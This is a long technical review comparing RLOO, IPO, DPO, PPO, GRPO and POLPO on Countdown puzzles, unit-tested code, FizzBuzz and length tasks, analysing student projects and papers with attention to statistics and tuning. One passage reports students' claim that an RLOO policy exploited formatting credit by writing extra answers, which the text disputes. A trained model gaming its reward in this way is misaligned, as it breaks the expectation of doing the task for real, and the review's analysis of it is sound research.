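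This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response, so small differences compound. If the current policy makes each token 1% more likely, a 200-token response has a weight of 7.3. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the weight is 0.13. One response can then count more than fifty times as much as another for reasons unrelated to its reward.

Sarvesh's first version of RLOO used the raw weights, and its average reward stayed near 0.4, about the same as after IPO. Clipping the weights to between 0.5 and 2.0 raised the average reward to about 0.6. With those limits, no response can have more than four times the weight of another. Unlike PPO's clip, this one applies to whole responses and gives each a nonzero weight.

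The increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is as large as the gap between IPO and RLOO. Someone who stopped at the first version would have concluded that RLOO adds nothing to IPO. However, Sarvesh reports only one run of each version and no figures for the size of the weights, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

Other projects give mixed evidence on clipping. In *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RLOO on Countdown*, Jerry Li (not the Li who compared 20 preference losses) at first never refreshed the copy of the model that generated the text, and the importance weights hit their upper limit of 10 in about 30% of batches. Refreshing the copy every 25 updates cut this to about 5%, but after 300 updates pass@1 was 0.403 with refreshing and 0.440 without. Kaushik and Goyal capped the weights at about 7.4, but the weights stayed close to 1 anyway. *cs224r-default-project-rloo* (ba144220, 2026) reports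 an average reward of 0.641 without the weights, slightly above Sarvesh's. Clipping probably matters a great deal when the copy generating text disagrees with the one being trained, and very little when they match.

### The same comparison in other projects

At least four other projects report pass@1 for all three stages. Two appear below by topic. One gave extra reward for valid intermediate steps, and the other varied the sampling temperature. The RLOO figures are for the standard method, without any such extension. For Sarvesh, the table gives the share of all responses that were correct.

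| Project | Test prompts | Samples per prompt | RLOO started from | SFT | IPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvesh | 50 | 16 | IPO | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.595 |
| Kaushik and Goyal | 50 | 16 | SFT | 0.316 | 0.376 | 0.440 |
| Jerry Li | 50 | 8 | IPO | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.478 |
| Step rewards | 50 | 16 | SFT | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | Not stated | 32 | Not stated | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

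RLOO scores highest in every replication, followed by IPO and then SFT. On average, IPO scores 0.065 more than SFT, and RLOO scores 0.137 more than IPO. In another project that started both methods from the same SFT model, IPO scored 0.363 and RLOO scored 0.483.

Pass@k at the largest number of samples shows no such pattern. From SFT to RLOO, it was unchanged for Sarvesh, rose by 0.04 for Kaushik and Goyal and by 0.06 for Jerry Li, and fell by 0.08 and 0.10 in the other two projects. Part of the fall may come from the temperature used in testing. In the temperature project, RLOO's pass@32 was 0.70 at the usual temperature of 0.6 but 0.78 at 1.5, where the model's answers vary more. SFT's best pass@32 was 0.84, at a temperature of 1.

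#### How far the agreement can be trusted

With 50 prompts and one sample each, a pass@1 near one half has a standard error of about 0.07. Taking 16 samples per prompt helps only a little because the set of prompts is still small, and Sarvesh's RLOO result still has a standard error of at least 0.047. One project reported 95% intervals of about ±3.5 points by treating its 800 responses as independent. Those intervals are too narrow because each prompt has 16 responses. Comparing methods on the same prompts removes some of the noise, but none of these reports includes an estimate of how much.

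The projects are also not fully independent. They share a base model and training data, and several print the same example puzzles, so they probably share the 50 test prompts too. If RLOO suits those prompts, every project will find the same advantage. Their agreement mainly shows that the result holds across different code and random seeds.

The assignment may have encouraged this ordering. According to Kaushik and Goyal, students had to reach a pass@1 of 0.25 with SFT, 0.35 with IPO and 0.45 with RLOO. They write that they met all three, although their RLOO model scored 0.440. Students had a reason to keep tuning their IPO model until it reached 0.35, at which point they could stop. Jerry Li lists seven IPO runs, tested on the same 50 prompts as the final models, and only the one used in the final pipeline scored above 0.35, at 0.3525.

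Results can vary more between repeated runs of one method than between methods. Kaushik and Goyal's main RLOO run reached a test accuracy of 0.44 after 40 updates and fell to 0.31 by update 50, while its accuracy on training prompts kept rising. When they ran RLOO again as a baseline for their curriculum experiment, with what they describe as the same settings, test accuracy peaked at 0.641. They do not explain the difference, which could come from chance, a different starting model or a different way of measuring accuracy.

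Sarvesh and Jerry Li compared a model trained with IPO to the same model after further training with RLOO, so their RLOO results include whatever IPO contributed. In the projects that started RLOO from SFT instead, RLOO still beat IPO by 0.06 to 0.12, a smaller lead than Sarvesh's 0.23.

None of these projects ran IPO on fresh pairs from the current policy, so they can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. They also did not run PPO. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown with those three policy-gradient methods. The trained models beat their base models on general reasoning tests, but the paper did not test DPO or IPO. The student results are therefore good evidence that training on fresh, exactly scored samples works better on Countdown than one round of IPO on stored pairs. They provide little evidence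 about PPO in particular, because RLOO lacks PPO's value network and token-level updates.

### IPO settings and the source of the pairs

IPO's small gain could reflect poor settings. In Jerry Li's sweep, a learning rate of 0.000005 at β = 0.1 lowered pass@1 from 0.338 to 0.300. The best run used β = 0.5, a learning rate of 0.000001 and five passes over the data instead of one. Li concludes that IPO needs gentle settings on this task, but the best run changed three settings at once and beat the SFT model by 0.015, far below the standard error.

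Li also points to the IPO loss, which ended at about 3.1 in the best run, at β = 0.5, and about 22 in an earlier run at β = 0.1. These losses are not comparable because they started at different values. The margin is zero when training begins, so the loss equals the square of the target, which is 25 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.5. The earlier run therefore ended slightly below its starting loss, and the best run ended at about three times its own. The average margin in the best run did move towards the target, so margins on individual pairs must have varied widely.

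Sarvesh gained 8 points with the same β, learning rate and number of passes that hurt performance in Li's sweep. ba144220 (2026), in *cs224r-default-project-ipo*, also used these settings and reports an average reward of 0.408, close to Sarvesh's 0.414 and well above Li's 0.361. Details such as batch size or the code for the loss may matter more than the settings Li varied.

Changing the pairs had a much larger effect. One 2026 project kept the IPO loss fixed and trained on five sets of pairs. The students took the first set from the course and made the others themselves, using the checker to make sure every chosen answer was correct.

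| Source of the pairs | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Course dataset | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Larger Qwen model, ordinary wrong answers rejected | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Larger Qwen model, well-formatted near misses rejected | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Solver program | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The solver wrote correct solutions to every problem, but in a uniform style, and IPO did worse with them than with the larger Qwen model's more varied solutions. It did worst with pairs from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A checker can guarantee that the labels are right, but not that the pairs are useful to a particular policy.

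The loss, as well as the source of the pairs, may partly explain the GPT-4o-mini result. In those pairs, the chosen and rejected responses share all their reasoning and differ only in the final expression. The project also divided log-probabilities by response length but kept β = 0.1, so the target margin of 5 applied to the average over all tokens. In a 200-token response where only the last ten tokens differ, those ten would have to supply a total margin of 1,000, or 100 each. Training toward that target could easily damage the policy's ability to write expressions. When the same project used GPT-4o-mini's problems as prompts for RLOO, pass@1 was 0.40.

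The 2025 assignment samples its pairs from the model's own distribution, but some of them may contain no correct solution. If every prompt had the response rates of Sarvesh's SFT model, about 22% of the usable pairs would contrast a tagged wrong answer with a missing one. Those pairs would teach the model only to use the tags.

### Runs that failed

In 2025 one project's RLOO model scored 0.12 on the course leaderboard, below the 0.18 of its best SFT model. The students put the SFT model's accuracy at about 9.6%. Because scores include the 0.1 credit for wrong answers, the RLOO model's 0.12 could mean anything from 2% to 12% correct. With a success rate near 10% and four samples per prompt, all four are wrong about two thirds of the time, so most prompts gave RLOO no correct answer to learn from. Each run also used only 1,000 prompts, or about 4,000 responses in a single pass. The students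 trained on their own reward, which gave credit for using the right numbers and for coming close to the target. The result is more a warning about starting from a weak model with little training than a test of RLOO with an exact reward.

Groups with identical rewards give RLOO no signal, and hard problems produce many of them. At a success rate of 5%, all eight responses are wrong 66% of the time. If all eight are wrong but only seven have tags, the advantages are −0.1 for the untagged response and about 0.014 for each of the others, so the update weakly trains formatting and does not train arithmetic.

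One remedy is to give partial credit for near misses. The project that varied the IPO pairs also trained RLOO with a reward that gave a wrong expression up to 0.6, depending on how close its value was to the target. An answer of 90 for a target of 98 earned 0.56 instead of 0.1. Accuracy during training rose from 0.35 to 0.75. The students report that RLOO improved from 0.48 to 0.60, but the first figure is pass@1 and the second is an average over several values of k. The new model's pass@1 was 0.47, so pass@1 did not improve. Closeness to the target is also an unreliable measure of progress, since an expression that equals 97 may need a complete rewrite to reach 98.

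The project on step rewards, listed in the table of results, was more successful. It gave a small reward for each valid arithmetic step and raised pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.60, a gain equivalent to five test prompts.

The order of the problems can also break training. When Kaushik and Goyal trained on four-number problems before three-number ones, test accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.08 within 20 updates and recovered only to 0.27. They take this as proof that the model needs easy problems early on. Groups with no correct answer are probably part of the cause, but zero advantages alone would leave the policy unchanged, so something else must have moved it. One candidate is the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output whether or not it is correct. They set it ten times as high as Sarvesh did, and it can dominate the update when the reward gives almost no signal.

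Kaushik and Goyal found no benefit from putting easy problems first. Accuracy peaked at 0.625, compared with 0.641 when the problems were in random order. In Sarvesh's best version of a similar curriculum, average reward rose from 0.617 to 0.652. Both differences are within the noise.

In another project, an easy-first curriculum made RLOO worse than the SFT model. The trained policy would find a correct answer and then keep writing new reasoning and answers until it ran out of space. The students attribute this to the 0.1 credit for tagged answers, which they think RLOO learned to exploit. But tags alone cannot earn more than 0.1, and the reward in this run was higher than in ordinary RLOO, so most of that reward must have come from correct answers to easy problems.

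GRPO with the same curriculum reached a pass@1 of 0.716, 8.4 points above ordinary RLOO. The students credit GRPO's clip and its division by the group's standard deviation. But the division also makes formatting more important. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is untagged, the untagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65. This is the same size as the +2.65 that a single correct answer gets among seven tagged wrong ones. If GRPO did prevent the failure, the clip is the more likely reason.

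## Programs scored by unit tests

A computer can score a program by running it on test inputs and checking the outputs, so code offers an exact reward on problems much closer to real work than number puzzles. In April 2024, Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on competitive programming problems, in the same paper as the theorem and toy tests described earlier. They trained Meta's Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, the first large models in this comparison. These models are dated now, but reinforcement learning from unit tests has spread. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call it a standard recipe.

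Unit tests are slightly less reliable than a checker for sums, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers the case it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues describe their tests as nearly perfect.

### From tests to rewards and pairs

The main benchmark, APPS, has problems at introductory, interview and competition levels. In the PPO runs, a program earned 10 if it passed every test for its problem and 0 otherwise, even if it passed 19 tests out of 20. With β set to 0.1, the reward gap of 10 gives PPO a target margin of 100 between a correct and an incorrect program, ten times the margin that rewards of 1 and 0 would give with the same β.

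DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected programs, which APPS does not supply. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled five programs per problem from the model and labelled them with the tests, a method they call iterated DPO. When none of the five passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen program. CodeContests, a harder benchmark, supplies both correct and incorrect programs, so they also ran ordinary DPO on those. They did not run IPO.

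*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a good reason to borrow dataset solutions, arguing that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good response that is missing from its pairs. But borrowing also changes what the policy learns from the pairs. The 34B SFT model solves only about 15% of the APPS test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were equally hard, the pairs for about 85% of them would consist of a correct program written by a person and a wrong one written by the model. The policy could then lower its loss by moving away from its own style of code, without learning much about correctness.

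### Results on APPS and CodeContests

The table shows pass@5 on the APPS test problems, in percent. The last column averages the three levels, weighted by their number of problems (1,000, 3,000 and 1,000).

| Model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 7B | Iterated DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
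| 13B | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| 13B | Iterated DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 34B | Iterated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

PPO beats iterated DPO at every size and level, but at 7B it scores slightly below SFT at all three levels. Xu and colleagues' abstract says that PPO surpasses other alignment methods "in all cases", which is true of DPO here but not of plain SFT. The 7B gap is too small to show that PPO made the model worse, since a score of 30% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.4 points. The result does show that PPO can fail to improve on SFT even with an exact reward and a careful implementation.

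PPO's gain over SFT grows from zero at 7B to 2.4 points at 13B and 6.9 at 34B. A better starting model writes correct programs more often, which gives PPO more to learn from, but SFT accuracy rises by only 3.4 points between the smallest and largest models, so this probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

Iterated DPO clearly hurt performance at 7B but had very little effect at 13B. In a separate 13B experiment, Xu and colleagues report an overall score of 12.8%, just above SFT. Most of the APPS results therefore don't amount to a collapse.

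On CodeContests, the 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one of ten programs, chosen from these using the public tests, also passed the hidden tests.

| 34B model, CodeContests | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

PPO also beat the best test score of DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, which was 16.4%, although AlphaCode scored higher than PPO on the validation problems, with 21.0%. The CodeContests test set has only 165 problems, of which PPO solved 37 and SFT solved 25. That lead is less than two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. PPO's lead over DPO is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems.

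### What kept PPO stable

On APPS, PPO with a batch size of 64 at first cut the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then added three changes cumulatively. The CodeContests column gives pass@1,000.

| 34B model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
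| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

**Advantage normalisation** subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 64 programs are correct and the value network wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for all of them. Correct programs have an advantage of 7 and wrong ones −3, so the positive advantages total 28 and the negative ones −180. Most of the update therefore lowers the probability of wrong programs. After normalisation, the advantages are about 3.87 and −0.26, and the two totals are equal in size.

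**Large batches** (512 by default) average each update over more programs. If the policy solves 2% of the problems it sees, a batch of 64 contains no correct program 27% of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always has one. Without a correct program, the differences between advantages come mainly from errors in the value network, and normalisation magnifies them. With the 13B model, performance improved at every level as the batch grew.

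**A moving reference model** is a running average of the policy's recent parameters. With it, the KL penalty discourages sudden changes but no longer ties the policy to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. A moving reference seems reasonable with an exact reward, but it would be riskier with a learned one.

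The penalty itself still helped. At 13B, PPO solved 13.0% of all APPS problems with β = 0 and 15.1% with β = 0.1, compared with 12.7% for SFT. Zhang and colleagues had dropped the penalty on the number puzzle because its reward was exact, but doing the same on APPS would have removed most of PPO's gain over SFT. The penalty may have helped on APPS because it helps keep answers varied, which improves pass@5.

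Advantage normalisation adds more than large batches in all four columns of Xu and colleagues' results, although they credit large batches with the biggest improvement. On introductory problems, normalisation only brought PPO back to the level of SFT, and the other two changes raised it above that level. Xu and colleagues added the changes in only one order, so it is unclear what each would do alone.

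The three changes to PPO made little difference on the chat task, where they raised the score on a learned reward from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.532 for SFT. Someone who tuned PPO on chat would hardly have noticed the problem. On introductory APPS problems, PPO without them would have scored 16 points below iterated DPO, so the ranking of the two methods depended on details of PPO unrelated to the reward.

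*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the popularity of GRPO and RLOO to the fact that training a value network is resource-intensive and unstable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is contested, and *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that the variant Dr. GRPO omits it.

### Why DPO did badly

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to a mismatch between the programs in the preference pairs and the programs the model would write. Their best evidence is an experiment with a 13B model on APPS in which they changed the reference model. DPO solved 12.8% of the problems with the SFT model, which is closer to the pairs, but only 0.24% with the pretrained model. PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. The pretrained model could already solve about 8.5% when the prompt included a few examples, so DPO seems to have failed to use, or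 even destroyed, an ability that PPO built on.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a plausible mechanism, the "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the responses that were already most likely, which can lead to repetitive text. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO lowered the probability of wrong programs from the dataset, and the trained model produced what Xu and colleagues call "meaningless code snippets". Iterated DPO lowered the probability of the model's own mistakes, which were more likely to begin with, and the model kept some ability to solve problems. This difference fits the theory, though iterated DPO still solved far fewer problems than SFT.

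Squeezing cannot fully explain why the chosen response loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that this never happens in the simple linear model first used to study the effect, but it often happens in real DPO runs. The paper attributes the loss to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) similarly argues that passing and failing programs by the same model are often nearly identical, so DPO penalises many correct tokens and needs a lot of data to find the few that matter. This could apply to iterated DPO when both programs came from the model, but it is a poor explanation when the chosen program came from the dataset, since the two would usually look quite different.

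#### Tuning and later DPO runs

Tuning may explain part of DPO's failure. For DPO, Xu and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.000001, varied the batch size, and stopped after one pass because performance had already deteriorated. They trained PPO with the three changes above for 16 passes and chose the best checkpoint on validation problems. The final APPS row of the PPO ablation is identical to the reported test result, so they apparently compared the PPO variants on the test problems.

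DPO's overall scores on APPS at 13B stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% for values of β from 0.05 to 0.2, so the choice of β within that range was not the problem. The paper reports no runs with a lower learning rate, the obvious thing to try when one pass of training makes a model worse.

More recent experiments show that DPO can work on code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) draws the passing and failing programs in each pair from one pool of candidates and uses half the learning rate of Xu and colleagues. Its DPO model solved 81.7% of the short Python problems in HumanEval.

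Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, provide a closer test because they also report the starting scores. They ran DPO on pairs of programs sampled from the current policy and used validation problems to choose among five learning rates. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, DPO raised accuracy from 30.0% to 39.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 62.4% to 66.3% for a 4-billion one. On introductory APPS problems, it raised a 1.5-billion model's accuracy from 20.5% to 21.7%. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward scored higher in all three cases, reaching 41.5%, 66.5% and 23.6%, but by no more than two points.

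So the DPO loss does not by itself ruin a model's code. These later runs differ from the 2024 ones in the models, the tuning, the source of the programs and the value of β, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Yamashita and colleagues used a β of 0.001.

#### Would IPO have helped?

The labels on these pairs are almost always correct, so nothing in DPO's loss limits the margin. With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin would have been 5, which a 300-token program can reach if the probability of each token changes by less than 2%. IPO would therefore probably have stopped the policy from changing further long before it produced nonsense.

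It is less likely that IPO would have matched PPO. A bounded margin limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and the pairs would still have contrasted people's code with the model's. The chosen program could still have become less likely, as it did under DPO. An IPO run on the same pairs would have helped identify the cause of DPO's collapse. If IPO had stayed near the SFT score, the most likely cause would be DPO's unlimited margin, whereas if it had also fallen to zero, the most likely cause would be the pairs.

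### FizzBuzz with an exact probability of success

With an all-or-nothing reward, every program gets the same score until the policy samples a complete solution, which is a weakness for both PPO and GRPO. Yamashita and colleagues (November 2026) studied this on a task small enough to calculate exactly how likely the policy is to write a correct program.

In FizzBuzz, a program receives a number and returns "Fizz" if 3 divides it, "Buzz" if 5 does, "FizzBuzz" if both do, and otherwise the number itself. The program checks three rules in order, and for each rule the policy picks a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. That makes 177 options per rule and about 5.5 million programs, of which two are correct. Both check 15 first, because a program that checks 3 first would return "Fizz" for 15. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate test. The policy consists of three lists of probabilities,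 so adding the probabilities of the two correct programs gives its exact success rate.

At the start, all options are equally likely and the success rate is about 1 in 2.8 million. Each run was limited to 512,000 programs, so the untrained policy would have only a 17% chance of finding a correct one.

#### Ranking programs by the tests they pass

The obvious remedy, rewarding the share of tests passed, can favour a program that needs more changes to become correct. For example, a program with the rules "3 Fizz, 5 Buzz, 15 FizzBuzz" fails only on the four multiples of 15 and passes 56 tests. A second program, with the rules "15 FizzBuzz, 3 Fizz, 15 Fizz", never returns "Buzz" and passes 52. Yet changing the last rule would correct the second program, while the first needs two changes.

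Yamashita and colleagues' method, POLPO, treats one program as better only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. These two programs stay unranked because each passes tests that the other fails. POLPO scores each program by DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀). A standard statistical model turns the scores into a probability for every ranking of eight sampled programs, and training raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with the known comparisons. With a single comparison, the training loss is exactly the DPO loss.

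The experiments compared POLPO with GRPO under both kinds of reward. Other runs used the POLPO loss with programs ranked by the number of tests passed. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, for three pairs of divisors.

| Divisors | GRPO, all or nothing | GRPO, share of tests | POLPO loss, ranked by share | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
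| 3 and 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

POLPO needed about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. When Yamashita and colleagues kept its loss but compared only complete solutions with all other programs, this version failed in every run, as all-or-nothing GRPO did. POLPO's advantage therefore comes from the programs that pass only some tests, and not from the ranking loss alone.

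The last pair of divisors, 3 and 11, shows how the share of tests passed can be misleading. Only one input up to 60, the number 33, is divisible by both. After 153,600 programs, GRPO, trained on the share of tests passed, passed 98% of tests on average, but its chance of passing the test for 33 was 0.03%, compared with 99.3% for POLPO. For GRPO, getting 33 right was worth one sixtieth of the reward, and programs partway to a full solution could lose more than that on other inputs.

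Partial credit mattered less when complete solutions were easier to find. With divisors only up to 15, the starting policy writes a correct program about once in 37,000 attempts. All-or-nothing GRPO succeeded in all five runs, using 131,000 programs on average, while POLPO needed 82,000. A misleading partial reward can be worse than none. GRPO rewarded by the share of tests passed succeeded in four runs, and the POLPO loss with programs ranked by that share succeeded in only one.

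All the methods in this task used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The task did not include PPO or IPO runs.

#### Partial passes on real programs

On real code, the starting model usually solves some of the problems already, so the gains are smaller. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, POLPO scored 44.7% on MBPP, compared with 41.5% for GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward and 42.5% for GRPO rewarded by the share of tests passed. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the three scores were 67.9%, 66.5% and 66.6%. On introductory APPS problems, they were 25.9%, 23.6% and 23.3%, but each came from a single training run, so POLPO's lead there could be chance.

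Li and colleagues studied the share-of-tests reward in more detail. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, on problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. The reward supplied more information than the all-or-nothing reward, since 47% of programs in the groups with differing rewards passed some tests but not all. It also sped up early learning in their main GRPO run. By the end of training, pass@1 was within 0.3 points of the score with the all-or-nothing reward in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower in the other. Pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four.

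Their explanation matches the FizzBuzz example. A program can pass many tests by brute force or by fitting the particular tests, while one small bug can make a nearly correct program fail most of them. When no program in a group passes every test, the partial rewards push the policy in conflicting directions and largely cancel. Rewarding the share of tests passed for the first third of training, then switching to all-or-nothing rewards, did not help either. It gave a pass@1 of 40.6%, the same as all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

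## Fresh samples or a fixed dataset: length rewards and checked mathematics

Most of the puzzle, Countdown and code experiments changed both the loss and the source of the responses, so PPO's or RLOO's advantage could come from either. Training with a DPO or IPO loss on fresh samples distinguishes between the two explanations.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues did this on small artificial tasks in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They also tested a third explanation. PPO, DPO and IPO raise the probability of good responses and lower that of bad ones, whereas SFT only raises the probability of its examples. Tajwar and colleagues call the downward push a "negative gradient". They compared four groups of methods.

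| | Only raises good responses | Also lowers bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | SFT on the chosen or best responses, offline RWR | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh responses | Online versions of the same methods | PPO, REINFORCE, online DPO and IPO |

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is a form of SFT that gives more weight to responses with higher rewards. Comparing the rows shows the effect of fresh samples, and comparing the columns shows the effect of making bad responses less likely.

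### Ten tokens and an exact reward

In the simplest task, the prompt is one of 100 tokens, numbered from 0 to 99, and the response is ten tokens from the same set. A formula scores each response token, and the reward is the average score. In one version, the score of token a is e^(−((a−70)/10)²), so the best response repeats token 70 and has a reward of 1. In the other version, the best token is 20.

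The starting policy favours low numbers, giving token 20 about eight times the probability of token 70. If it draws tokens independently, ten 70s in a row are about a billion times less likely than ten 20s. The first version therefore requires a large move away from the starting policy, while the second requires a small one.

This is one of the few experiments to run both PPO and IPO on the same exactly computed reward. The policy was a network with 0.9 million parameters. For each experiment, Tajwar and colleagues searched over ten learning rates and used five random seeds. They kept IPO's β at 0.05 throughout. The table gives the results when the best token was 70.

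| Method | Average reward | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| Online RWR | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Online IPO | 0.92 | 0.12 |

IPO trailed PPO by 0.10 when trained on stored pairs and matched it when trained on fresh ones. Online RWR, which uses fresh samples but has no term that pushes down the probability of poor responses, finished in between. So on this task PPO's advantage over offline IPO came from its data, not its loss. However, an online run collected new responses 100 times, so part of the gain may come from having more data as well as fresher data.

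Fresh samples mattered less when the best token was 20. Online IPO still beat offline IPO, but methods that trained on older samples lost much less than in the first version.

### Rewards that depend only on length

Tajwar and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on tasks where the true reward depends only on response length. A program can measure length exactly, so it can label every pair correctly.

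| Task | Which response wins | Responses in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | The shorter one | Typical of the starting model |
| Mode length | The one closer to 203 tokens, the average in the dataset | Typical of the starting model |
| Skewed length | The shorter one | 95% cut to a random, usually short length, 5% ordinary |

PPO trained against a reward model learned from the labelled pairs, and online DPO also used the reward model to rank its fresh responses. The exact reward, true length, served only to measure the results. Fresh sampling therefore gave these methods no new correct labels, and could help only by letting them apply the reward model to responses that were not in the pairs.

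The next table gives the average length of the trained model's responses in tokens, where lower is better. The figures in brackets show the reported variation.

| Method | Minimum length | Skewed length |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| Online RWR | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| Online DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Although PPO trains on fresh samples, it did not beat offline DPO on either task. It did worse on minimum length, and on skewed length the results vary too much to tell which is better. Fresh samples did help DPO on skewed length, where online DPO reached the best possible result and offline DPO did not. Online DPO converged in 0.4 hours on both tasks, while PPO took 4.8 hours on minimum length and 7.3 on skewed length.

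PPO's settings may have limited its performance. Tajwar and colleagues tried four values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5, but list only one starting value for PPO's KL coefficient, 0.2, which the trainer then adjusted automatically. A KL penalty is large on a task whose best response is empty. If the starting model ends its response immediately once in a million attempts, a policy that always does so loses 2.8 points of reward to the penalty at a coefficient of 0.2.

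#### When fresh samples made no difference

On mode length, all the methods did about equally well. The starting model already wrote responses of roughly the right length, so the policy needed little change and the stored responses covered the lengths that earned high reward. SFT on the chosen responses did as well as DPO there, although DPO was far better on the other two tasks. Fresh samples and lowering the probability of rejected responses don't help much when the starting model's usual responses are already close to the best ones.

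Tajwar and colleagues also varied how old PPO's samples were. Each update used 64 responses, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy that was three updates old. Generating smaller batches more often shortened responses faster on minimum and skewed length but made little difference on mode length.

A second test is hard to reconcile with this. PPO did about as well with eight updates on the same responses as with one, although the later updates again used old samples. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping, but PPO used clipping in both tests. The effect of using samples that are a few updates old therefore remains unclear.

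#### What pushing bad responses down can do

The downward push can also make the chosen responses less likely, as it did in the code experiments. On the ten-token task with few prompts, offline IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With more prompts, it lowered both, and the freed probability went to responses outside the dataset. IPO's fixed target for the margin did not prevent this.

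Tajwar and colleagues attribute the speed of these methods to the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Training against a penalised reward minimises the divergence of the policy from the best policy, while SFT on weighted responses minimises the divergence of the best policy from the policy. Suppose two responses each have probability p now and should end with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05. If each response has its own parameter and the learning rate is η, one step of training against the penalised reward changes their log-odds by ηp·ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3ηp, while one step of weighted SFT changes them by η(0.5 − 0.05), or 0.45η.

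The first method is faster at p = 0.3 (0.69η against 0.45η) but slower at p = 0.1 (0.23η). By this argument, SFT is faster when the probability is below about 0.2. The argument can therefore explain how PPO quickly moves probability between responses that are already common, but not how PPO would find a good response that the policy rarely gives.

### Mathematics with an answer checker

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a team at Meta varied the age of the samples used to train a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition-style problems from the NuminaMath dataset. They used an exact reward throughout. A program compared each final answer with the known one, treating 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

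For DPO, the team sampled several responses to each problem and paired a random correct one with a random incorrect one. They skipped a problem if all its responses were correct or all were incorrect, which happened about half the time.

#### The resampling interval

One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them. The generating copy receives the latest weights every s updates. At s = 1, every update uses responses from the current policy, so training is online. If the generating copy never changes, s is infinite and training is offline. The team calls everything in between semi-online. At s = 100, with 64 pairs per update, the policy trains on up to 6,400 pairs from the generating copy before that copy receives new weights.

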